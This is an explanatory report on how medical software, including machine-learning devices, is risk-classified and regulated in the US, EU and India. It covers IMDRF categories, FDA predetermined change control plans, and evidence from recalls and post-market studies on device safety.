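# Software as a Medical Device as a Template for Regulating AI Products

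## What counts as medical software, and how is its risk sorted?

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. Examples include a program that reads brain scans for signs of stroke and a phone app that listens for interrupted breathing at night. The term comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators whose documents are not binding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and India all draw on the forum's work. Many of these programs now use machine learning, so medical regulators have had to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) products need checking before sale, and how thoroughly. This experience has made their rules a candidate model for regulating AI products outside medicine.

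### Why the hardware rules did not fit

Medical device rules were first developed for machines and implants. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) notes that these rules focused on physical harm, the transfer of energy or substances into or out of the body, how invasive a device was, how close it came to sensitive organs, and how long it stayed in use. A program that reads scans scores very low on all these measures, but it can still seriously harm a patient by wrongly reporting to a doctor that a tumour is harmless.

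Software is also hard to supervise. It runs on ordinary phones, computers and cloud servers, and the same program may behave differently on each. Copies spread outside the maker's control. Makers change their programs often but frequently leave users to install the updates, so several versions can be in use at once. Regulators also have to work out how to approve a product that keeps changing.

### The 2013 definition

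IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) introduced its title term to replace "standalone software". It defined SaMD as software with one or more medical purposes that it performs "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software counts as part of a device if it is needed for the device's medical purpose.

An app that lets a doctor view images from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner on a phone to make a diagnosis is SaMD, because the scanner does its job without the app. The code that drives an infusion pump's motors is not SaMD, because the pump cannot deliver a drug without it. Regulators oversee that code as a component of the pump. Physical location does not matter, so a program that helps to detect breast cancer is SaMD even if it runs on a general-purpose computer inside the imaging machine. Software that a machine needs is part of the machine even if the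 maker sells it separately.

Other programs fall outside the definition because they have no medical purpose. Software that schedules appointments, encrypts a device's data for transmission or predicts when an X-ray tube will wear out may be important to a hospital, but it does not diagnose or treat anyone.

Whether a program has a medical purpose depends on its intended use. IMDRF defined this as the maker's objective intent, as shown in the specifications, instructions and other information the maker provides. It added that this information may include sales and marketing material, so a company cannot safely state a modest purpose in the manual and advertise a bolder one. The maker's claims are still the starting point, both for deciding whether software has a medical purpose and for sorting its risk.

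### Two factors and four categories

The 2014 framework lists sixteen things that can affect the danger to a patient, including the stage of the disease, how far users rely on the output, whether they could spot an error, and how good the clinical evidence is. The working group then kept only those that a statement of intended use can reveal and grouped them into two factors.

One factor is how significant the software's information is to the healthcare decision. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It drives clinical management if it guides the next step by aiding treatment or diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or picking up early signs of disease. It informs clinical management if it only gathers information or sets out options, and no one will act on its output immediately or soon.

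The other factor is how serious the patient's situation or condition is. A situation or condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, accuracy still matters a great deal, for example to avoid a needless biopsy, but the disease progresses moderately fast, is often curable and normally leaves the user time to notice a wrong recommendation. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor interventions.

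| What the software does | In a critical condition | In a serious condition | In a non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact on the patient or on public health, and category I the lowest. One step down on either factor lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. As a result, a program that diagnoses a minor complaint falls in category II, as does one that lists treatment options for a dying patient.

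In the working group's examples, category IV includes software that distinguishes a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding, so that doctors can choose the treatment. Category III includes an app that detects interrupted breathing and sounds a tone to rouse the sleeper. Category II includes a program that analyses heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat, and category I includes one that stores old blood pressure readings for later review.

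A product with several uses takes the highest category that any of those uses would receive. A program keeps its own category when it becomes a module in a larger system. The maker must review the category if a change to the software alters its stated use. If lay people will use a program for a serious condition without support from specialised professionals, the condition counts as critical, which raises the product by one category.

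It is hard to tell from the group's own examples how strictly it meant this last rule. It put an insulin-dose calculator for diabetic patients in category II, as an aid to treatment in a serious condition, without saying whether a professional supports the patient. If none does, the rule would seem to require category III.

### The maker's claim decides

Two of the examples assess whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign. One program calculates the fractal dimension of the lesion and surrounding skin (a measure of how irregular the pattern is), maps the lesion's growth and provides the diagnosis. The other takes pictures or monitors growth to supplement the other information a healthcare provider uses to reach a diagnosis. The working group treated the condition as critical in both cases, but put the program that provides the diagnosis in category IV and the other in category III.

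The techniques also differ, but they don't affect the category. If the maker of the fractal program described it as an aid to a dermatologist who also weighs other evidence, it would drop to category III without any change to the code. The category also wouldn't rise if busy doctors came to treat the "aid" as a verdict. IMDRF warned that users may get used to a program and stop questioning its output, but it dealt with this danger through advice to makers and users. Sorting by claims is practical because a regulator can read a claim before anyone has used the product. It also gives makers a reason to claim a more limited use than they expect.

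The working group stated that transparency also does "not influence the determination of the category". An algorithm that nobody can interpret and a simple decision tree fall into the same category if their makers claim the same use for them. The group still called transparency important and urged makers to disclose the limits of their algorithms and data so that users can question the output.

US law gives transparency more weight at an earlier stage, when deciding whether software is a device. Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* sets out the criteria; software that analyses medical images, for example, cannot qualify for this exclusion. According to the National Law Review, a program is likely to avoid device regulation under the FDA's January 2026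 guidance if it relies on ordinary clinical information, offers options and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate. Developers whose programs obscure their logic should expect oversight.

### Classes and routes to market in the United States

The forum's categories have no legal force of their own. IMDRF described the framework as "not a regulatory classification" and compared it to the grading of lasers, which rates how hazardous a laser is without setting legal controls. Each country has to set its own legal controls for medical software.

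The United States had device classes long before it had a word for SaMD. They go back to the Medical Device Amendments of 28 May 1976, as Sutton (2015), an FDA official, explained in a training talk. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives the scheme:

- Class I, for low to moderate risk, carries "general controls", the basic duties that apply to all devices, such as proper labelling.
- Class II, for moderate to high risk, adds "special controls" written for the particular type of device, such as a required performance test.
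- Class III, for high risk, carries the general controls and requires premarket approval.

In the US, FDA assigns a class to each type of device. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* reports about 1,700 generic types in 16 medical specialties, and a maker usually starts by finding its product's type. Some types are exempt from review before sale. The rest have three main routes to market.

The usual route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. People have long disputed whether this comparison proves enough about safety. Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route, because the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

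A new kind of device has no predicate, so it falls automatically into Class III, however mild its risks. De Novo classification lets the FDA place it in Class I or II instead, if general or special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. At first, a maker had to apply for 510(k) clearance, be turned down, and then request a new classification within 30 days. Congress added a direct route in 2012, according to the FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*.

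After a successful De Novo request, the new device can serve as a predicate, so competitors with a similar product can use the 510(k) route, which FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls "less burdensome". For an unfamiliar kind of software, the first company does most of the work of establishing the controls.

There is no fixed conversion from IMDRF categories to US device classes, so a category IV program is not automatically a Class III device. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the three-by-three table to help makers and regulators identify risk more clearly. The FDA does not always keep guidance based on the forum's work, however. *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (McCarty, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of SaMD, which set out principles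 agreed among the forum's members.

### How Europe and India turned the table into law

Other jurisdictions went further and tied the categories to legal classes. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and its Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or therapy is in class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. In 2019 the European Commission published guidance explaining that the rule was meant to mirror the forum's framework and giving an indicative conversion from the forum's categories to the EU classes. *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), from India's drug and device regulator, CDSCO, carries over the whole grid for standalone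 software and replaces the category numbers with the country's legal classes, A to D.

| IMDRF category | EU class (indicative) | Indian class |
|---|---|---|
| IV | III | D |
| III | IIb | C |
| II | IIa | B |
| I | IIa | A |

The fit is looser than the table suggests. Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that a decision based on it might do, and its wording doesn't distinguish between diagnosing, driving care and informing it. In one of the Commission's examples, software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with BRCA mutations is put in class IIa because it only informs the management of a critical disease. Read literally, the rule might put it in class III, since a bad choice of chemotherapy can kill. India softened the forum's rule on lay users, saying that unsupported use in a serious condition "may be considered" critical where the forum had written "should".

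Rule 11 as written also leaves virtually no medical software in class I, Europe's lowest risk class, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the rule. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the aim was to align it with the IMDRF categories and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. But Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above even after the change. The existing rule applies for now, and a UK Government memorandum puts adoption of the amendment in the second quarter of 2027.

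Even officials who use the same grid can place similar products differently. In a 2014 example, the forum put heart-rate software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat in category II, because the working group judged the condition serious. The European Commission put an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and guides a physician's diagnosis in category III, where the grid places software that drives care in a critical condition. The descriptions are similar enough to suggest that the category depends largely on how officials judge the disease, which the table doesn't settle.

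### What the 2025 document added

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), known as N81, supplements the forum's 2014 framework without replacing it. It covers all medical device software, including the code inside machines. The working group abandoned the idea that a grid could settle every case. It offers a longer description of the product, which each country can use to assign its own class, and does not prescribe a single "correct" category for any device.

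That description covers much of what the 2014 table left out. Makers should consider how far the software acts without a person's approval, from output that a user merely takes into account to output that takes effect with no user involved. They should also consider whether users can follow its logic, where its input data come from, and whether it changes by itself or only when the maker or user updates it.

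An example shows why autonomy should be a separate risk factor. A program searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes, and refers those who score above a threshold to a clinician. It looks fairly low-risk on the 2014 factors because the condition is not urgent and a professional reviews the output. But the clinician sees only the patients the program flags, and so cannot catch cases that the program wrongly scores below the threshold. IMDRF still judged the risk fairly low, partly because routine care offers other chances to notice the symptoms.

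The document keeps intended use central and supplies a model statement with blanks for the purpose, disease, patients, users, setting, inputs, outputs and place in the clinical workflow. It advises makers to be specific and to avoid open-ended language. That advice is reasonable for a program that finds prediabetes but much harder to follow for a general-purpose model, because its maker cannot list every task in advance.

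## How can a regulator approve software that keeps changing?

The FDA judges a device as it stands when the maker applies, and expects it to stay largely the same in use, as most hardware does. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* points out that makers expect AI devices to change after release. Such changes often require another application.

### When an update needs permission

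FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, describes when a software change needs the agency's permission. The maker of a device with 510(k) clearance must apply again if a change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, changes a safeguard against such harm, or significantly affects clinical performance. It can record smaller changes in its own files. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplementary application.

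Retraining a model on new data will often cross these lines, because the purpose of retraining is to change how the model performs. A company that retrained its program every month might have to file twelve applications a year. If the program learned from each new patient, the company would have no stable version to submit.

The FDA therefore distinguished two kinds of algorithm. A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. The agency's examples range from look-up tables to complex classifiers. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one answer in January and another in June. The algorithm first learns how to change, and the update happens when the new version goes into use. Between these two stages, a person or an automatic check can test the new version. The AI programs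 that the FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked.

The agency also sorted changes into three overlapping kinds. A performance change makes the program better at the same job with the same kind of data, for example by retraining it to find more of the suspicious lesions on mammograms. An input change lets it use data from a new source, such as another manufacturer's scanner, or of a new type, such as blood-oxygen readings alongside heart rate. A change related to intended use alters what the maker claims for the product. For example, the maker might start offering the program for children as well as adults, or presenting its output as a definitive diagnosis instead of an aid to diagnosis.

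### Approving the changes in advance

The FDA proposed letting a maker submit a plan for future changes with its first application. If the agency accepted the plan and the product, the maker could make those changes without applying again. It would document each change, tell users about it, and report periodically to the agency on its updates and how the product performed in real use.

The plan would have two parts. The "SaMD Pre-Specifications" would list what may change, drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original product. The "Algorithm Change Protocol" would set out how the maker will collect data, retrain the algorithm, test the result and release it.

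In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a program reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes and moves suspected misplacements up the radiologist's queue. The maker's plan covers improving the program's accuracy and having it alert nurses once it reaches a set level of performance. The maker retrains the program on real-world data, accuracy improves, and testing confirms which cases the program can flag with high confidence. The program may then start alerting nurses to those cases without further FDA review. The maker also trains an algorithm to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. The FDA may require a new application for this algorithm because the task is new, even though the methods are similar to those in the plan.

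The FDA did not want developers to use these plans to turn a low-risk product into a high-risk one. For example, a program that helps manage healing scars could not become a melanoma detector this way, however good its protocol. The agency also warned that it might need new powers from Congress to implement the scheme fully.

### Judging the company instead

The discussion paper borrowed from a more radical idea that the FDA was already testing in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, launched in July 2017. If a company reliably builds good software and monitors how it performs, the regulator might be able to check the company thoroughly and each product lightly.

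The FDA's precertification pilot ended in September 2022 with *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under the agency's existing legal powers. Much of the trouble was legal and administrative. A federal agency needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or organisations, so the FDA enrolled nine participants. It could formally apply the approach only through De Novo classification, which left it with few devices to study. Any special controls it wrote for a participant's device would also have bound later makers of equivalent devices, including companies it had never appraised. The FDA also could not make participants provide more information than the law already required.

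The FDA deliberately did not fix its criteria for the appraisals in advance, and the early results were too unspecific to support regulatory decisions. It collected 250 indicators and metrics of company performance, covering areas such as complaints, defects and security, but struggled to harmonise what different companies supplied. The agency also tried replacing some of the usual software paperwork with summaries of the appraisals. Moderately detailed summaries left reviewers with more questions than they resolved, and reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company was certified or a full report.

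Congress could remove the legal obstacles, and the FDA asked for a new law, but one problem would remain under any law. The agency found that appraising a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This seems unsurprising, because a company's good habits make a bad product less likely but don't show how many strokes a particular program misses.

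The FDA found in the pilot that examining a company's processes could save reviewers from going over the same information for each product. The agency thought a future system might use these appraisals to shorten reviews, so that reviewers could concentrate on information specific to the product.

### How the plan became law

The FDA had more success with change plans. It had accepted some for gene-sequencing tests before 2019, through De Novo classification. In January 2021 the FDA responded to comments on the discussion paper with an action plan to issue draft guidance on change plans, support good practice in machine learning, make devices more transparent to users, develop methods for evaluating and improving algorithms, and run pilots for monitoring real-world performance.

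Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device statute. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a change consistent with a PCCP the agency has cleared or approved does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval, even if it normally would. The agency may also set performance requirements for changes under the plan and require the maker to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

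The section also covers competitors that want to use a device with a PCCP as the predicate for their own 510(k) applications. They must compare their products with the version that the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Otherwise, companies could compare new products with software that no reviewer had seen.

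The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final text on 4 December 2024. Like other FDA guidance, it contains recommendations, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that little had changed from the draft, apart from a scope widened from machine learning to all AI. Healthcare Dive also noted a new section on tracking versions of a plan.

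The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 and, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The likely cuts are the 2024 text's citation of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its definition of AI, which came from a 2023 executive order. The change seems to have been minor and political. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency still asks for the same three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making them, and an assessment of their impact.

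### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the maker lists each change it intends to make and explains why. The FDA advises keeping the list short and including only specific changes that the maker can test. A plan to raise sensitivity from one stated figure to another by retraining on new scans might be specific enough, but a plan to "improve the algorithm" would not. The maker also says how often it expects to update the software, whether a person or the software will implement the changes, and whether every customer will get the same version. A hospital with unusual patients might get its own version if the maker explains which local conditions justify it.

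The FDA became more cautious about intended use between 2019 and 2024. Changes under a plan must now keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its indications for use, which cover the condition and the patients it is for. The agency believes it would struggle to judge most changes to the indications in advance. The 2024 examples again include the feeding-tube program, but its plan now covers better sensitivity and compatibility with more X-ray machines, and no longer includes the alert to nurses.

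The modification protocol comes next, and does most of the work. For every listed change, it covers four things:

- **Data:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test data away from the people and processes that train the model. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data and represent the patients who will use the device.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what sets off retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a drift in the data over time.
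- **Testing:** the study design, the measures of performance, the statistical tests, and the results a new version must achieve.
- **Release:** how the maker will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for going back to an earlier version.

The maker should test each new version against both the previous version and the original device. If each version only had to come close to the last one, a program could lose a little accuracy with every update and end up much worse than the product the FDA authorised.

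Finally, in the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the tests in the protocol keep those risks under control. The maker considers each change separately, then how one affects another, then all of them together, because changes that are harmless separately can cause problems in combination. For example, a program might work well with a new camera or a new group of patients, but make mistakes when both are new.

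The FDA reviews the plan with the product. If it finds problems with the plan that the maker cannot resolve, it may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. The FDA also judges the company to some extent. It must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the maker's production methods break the quality rules, and in serious cases it can withhold 510(k) clearance for the same reason.

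### When a change fails or falls outside the plan

If a new version misses its target, the maker must record the failure and keep that version off the market. The maker may run the test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, say, a faulty file spoiled the results, but the company that wants to release the update makes the first judgement about the cause.

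A change can also violate the plan because the company departs from the protocol, even when the product itself is fine. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the change, but the company cannot use the reference standard (the agreed way of establishing the right answer) that the protocol specifies. Because it substitutes another, it needs a new application.

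Unexpected improvements also require a new application if the plan doesn't cover them. In another example, the maker of an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable retrains it to catch more cases. The new version catches no more than before, but it can predict instability before it begins. Although this could be more valuable than the planned improvement, the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must apply again before it can advertise and release the new ability.

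Changing a device in breach of its plan is illegal. US law generally treats the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires an application too, although the FDA says it will focus its review on what has changed.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its authorised plan allows the company to retrain the program on new X-rays of adults. Before releasing each version, the company must test it on 400 new X-rays from patients with a collapsed lung. The share of these cases that the program detects is its sensitivity. The plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 90%.

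| Update | Cases found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: retrained on adults | 372 of 400 | 93% | About 90.5% to 95.5% | The company may release it |
| B: retrained on adults | 364 of 400 | 91% | About 88.2% to 93.8% | The company may not release it |
| C: adds children | Not covered by the plan | – | – | Ordinary review |

The interval for update A is 0.93 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 400), or 93% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. Update B also scored above 90%, but with only 400 cases the company cannot rule out a true sensitivity of around 88%. A version must find at least 371 of the 400 to pass by this formula.

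A larger test would narrow the interval, so a program that found 91% of cases would pass if the company tested it on about 3,150 of them. The plan therefore has to set the number of cases beforehand, or the company could keep adding X-rays until a borderline version passed. The plan would also need a limit on false alarms, since a program that flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100%.

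Update C might be excellent, and the company might have tested it on thousands of children. But the plan doesn't mention children, and nobody at the FDA has considered what a fair test on them would be.

### Retraining on a schedule, or learning all the time?

The 2019 paper began with programs that learn continuously, and in principle the FDA allows plans for them. Its 2024 guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that a person must implement. But the agency is more cautious about automatic changes. It says only that it "will consider" plans for them, suggests that makers set firm limits on how far the software can alter itself, and recommends that they talk to its reviewers first.

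The guidance describes six hypothetical devices, and in each the maker prepares a change, tests it and then releases it. When the final guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. So in practice a PCCP looks mainly like a way to replace one locked version with another without a new application. This is a good deal less ambitious than the approach in the 2019 paper, but it is much easier to supervise, because there is always a finished version to test before it reaches patients.

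Few products have a plan. *April 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counted three with plans among the 27 AI devices that the FDA authorised that month, or 11%. A single month is a small sample, but IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* gives a similar figure, 10.2% of new AI clearances by 2025. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices were not using plans between 2023 and 2025, which they called a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

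Uptake may be low partly because the final guidance is new. The design of the plans probably matters too, because a company has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before it has sold the first version. If it expects to update the product only once or twice, filing an ordinary 510(k) each time may be less work.

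## Has this system kept medical AI safe and effective?

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them (76%), close to the 77% that *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) gave for July 2025. Most entries (1,553, or 96%) went through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is equivalent to an older one. The rest went through De Novo classification (40) or premarket approval (21).

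By Mesko's count, the yearly number of new AI-enabled medical devices rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Other figures that circulated in 2026, including a total of 1,451 devices at the end of 2025, 295 of them new, don't match FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Lee and Youn downloaded the list on 1 March 2026 and reported in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that it had 1,430 devices with decisions by the end of 2025, 331 of them from that year. The count for a year can also rise afterwards, because FDA adds late entries once it has published their summaries.

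Each entry on the list is an authorisation, so a new version that needed its own application gets a separate entry. The list also includes both SaMD and machines that contain AI, such as scanners, which affects how the recall figures should be interpreted.

### The evidence before sale

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023. Nearly half (323) did not give a study design. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had data on patient outcomes, such as survival. Only 31 summaries described the demographics of study participants. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300.

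These gaps are in the public record, and the FDA's reviewers may have seen more. Not every product needs a trial that follows patients for years. A program that measures a tumour, for example, can be compared with experts measuring the same tumour. But an accurate measurement doesn't guarantee that anyone gets better treatment, and clearance does not necessarily require proof of better clinical outcomes, according to a report quoted by Stanford Medicine (2025). The public record therefore contains much more evidence about whether these programs give correct answers than about whether patients benefit.

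### What recalls can show

A recall may mean withdrawing a device or just correcting it, for example with a software patch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

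One product can weigh heavily in recall counts. In Lin and colleagues' data, a single device accounted for 27 of 113 recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting each device once. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall.

| Type of device | Devices | Devices with a recall |
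|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The large difference in recall risk between devices with and without a clinical study shrinks after adjusting for other features. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. The two papers make it plausible that better testing prevents recalls, but they don't prove it.

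The low figure for standalone software is encouraging for SaMD, but hardware tends to fail in ways that people notice. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a cracked probe handle and grease that left marks on head scans. Most of the recalls involved software, but often the fault was ordinary, such as a program that was slow to start or brought up the wrong patient's scan. If a program misses more tumours than it should, the problem may go unnoticed until someone compares its answers with later diagnoses.

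### What adverse-event reports leave out

Makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. The agency keeps these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so these aren't necessarily the worst products. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate failure rates from it.

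All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but neither contained any reason to think the device was responsible.

Better reports would only partly help, because each describes a single case and many AI faults show up only across a group. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be correct, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is inaccurate, but no single case would reveal that. MAUDE also has no way to record drift, in which a program loses accuracy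 as patients or medical practice change.

The small number of recalls is therefore weak evidence of safety. It suggests that AI devices rarely cause sudden, obvious harm, but it gives little information about slow or hidden failures.

### New hospitals and later years

Researchers can look for hidden failures directly by testing programs on data from outside sources. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) cites a 2022 review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology. On outside data, 70 did worse than in their developers' own tests. Performance fell by 5% or less for about half of the systems and by more than 20% for a few. The review covered published research, so it doesn't give a failure rate for FDA-cleared products, but it is a good reason to distrust a test that uses data from only one source.

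A model's performance can also decline over time. *Validation is not enough* explains that hospitals keep changing their workflows, records and computer systems after a model arrives, so it soon operates under different conditions from those in which it was tested. Vela and colleagues studied 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields and found that 91% got worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, warns against treating that figure as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate.

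Hospitals do much of the work of noticing problems. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) cites research finding that 61% of US hospitals that used AI had checked its accuracy locally, and 44% had checked it for bias on their own data. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals are more likely to rely on the seller's assurances. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner quoted by Stanford Medicine, says no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. The research and Califf's claim could both be right if hospitals test a program when they buy it but not afterward.

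### The case against equivalence

Kim argues that the problem starts with 510(k) clearance itself. The statute requires a new device to have the same intended use as its predicate, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Kim thinks neither test works for machine learning. Two models can have the same design and training data and still perform differently. In one experiment he describes, researchers repeatedly retrained the language model BERT, changing only the random starting values in its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Similar technology is therefore poor evidence of similar performance. When the technology differs, the result depends on what FDA reviewers consider a "different question", and he finds their standard unclear and very permissive.

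His main example is WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020. Its chain of predicates goes back through products without AI to 1991, when the agency's records of the chain begin. Lin and colleagues report that one-third of 510(k)-cleared AI devices descend from non-AI devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* adds that gaps in evidence can pass down such a chain, because many of the older devices never had rigorous clinical testing either.

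Kim also thinks the device classes no longer reflect risk. Only 16 of 1,247 AI devices (1.3%) were in Class III, compared with 22% of all devices that needed FDA review between 2016 and 2024. A program that analyses snoring and one that assesses strokes in their first six hours are both in Class II. The IMDRF's grid would almost certainly separate them, because it accounts for how urgent the condition is. Special controls could make up for such broad classes, but Kim reports that the five largest categories of AI device, which hold nearly half the total, have none that deal with AI.

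He overstates one part of the case when he describes 510(k) as having no requirements for testing, "clinical or otherwise". The FDA can ask for data when it needs them to judge equivalence, and special controls can require performance tests. Ren and colleagues found a clinical performance study for more than half of their devices. A fairer criticism is that the amount and quality of testing vary too much.

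Kim proposes letting an AI device claim a predicate only if it performs at least as well as that predicate on recent data that its developers did not use for training. This test would be far cheaper than a clinical trial and would catch some of the programs that do well only on familiar data, but it would not catch later drift. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirmatory evidence, which would give companies a reason to keep checking their devices. Kim would go further and regulate medical AI like drugs or, preferably, give it a new centre within the FDA.

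### The case for lighter review

Most of these products do something fairly narrow. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was measuring things in medical images. A radiologist who doubts a measurement can look at the same scan and ignore the program. A full clinical trial for each tool would be slow and expensive, and the maker might have retrained the program before the results came out.

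The existing process already seems to deter some companies. Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) reports that some makers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation, while others avoid making medical claims so that their products aren't subject to FDA regulation, but it doesn't say how many. An opinion piece, RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), argues that review before sale leans towards refusal because it feels like the only chance to stop a bad device. The FDA's list can't show whether this is true, since it contains only authorised products. The piece calls for periodic reassessment instead, much as doctors have to renew their credentials. Paragon Health Institute also favours targeted monitoring after sale, using existing safety processes to limit the burden.

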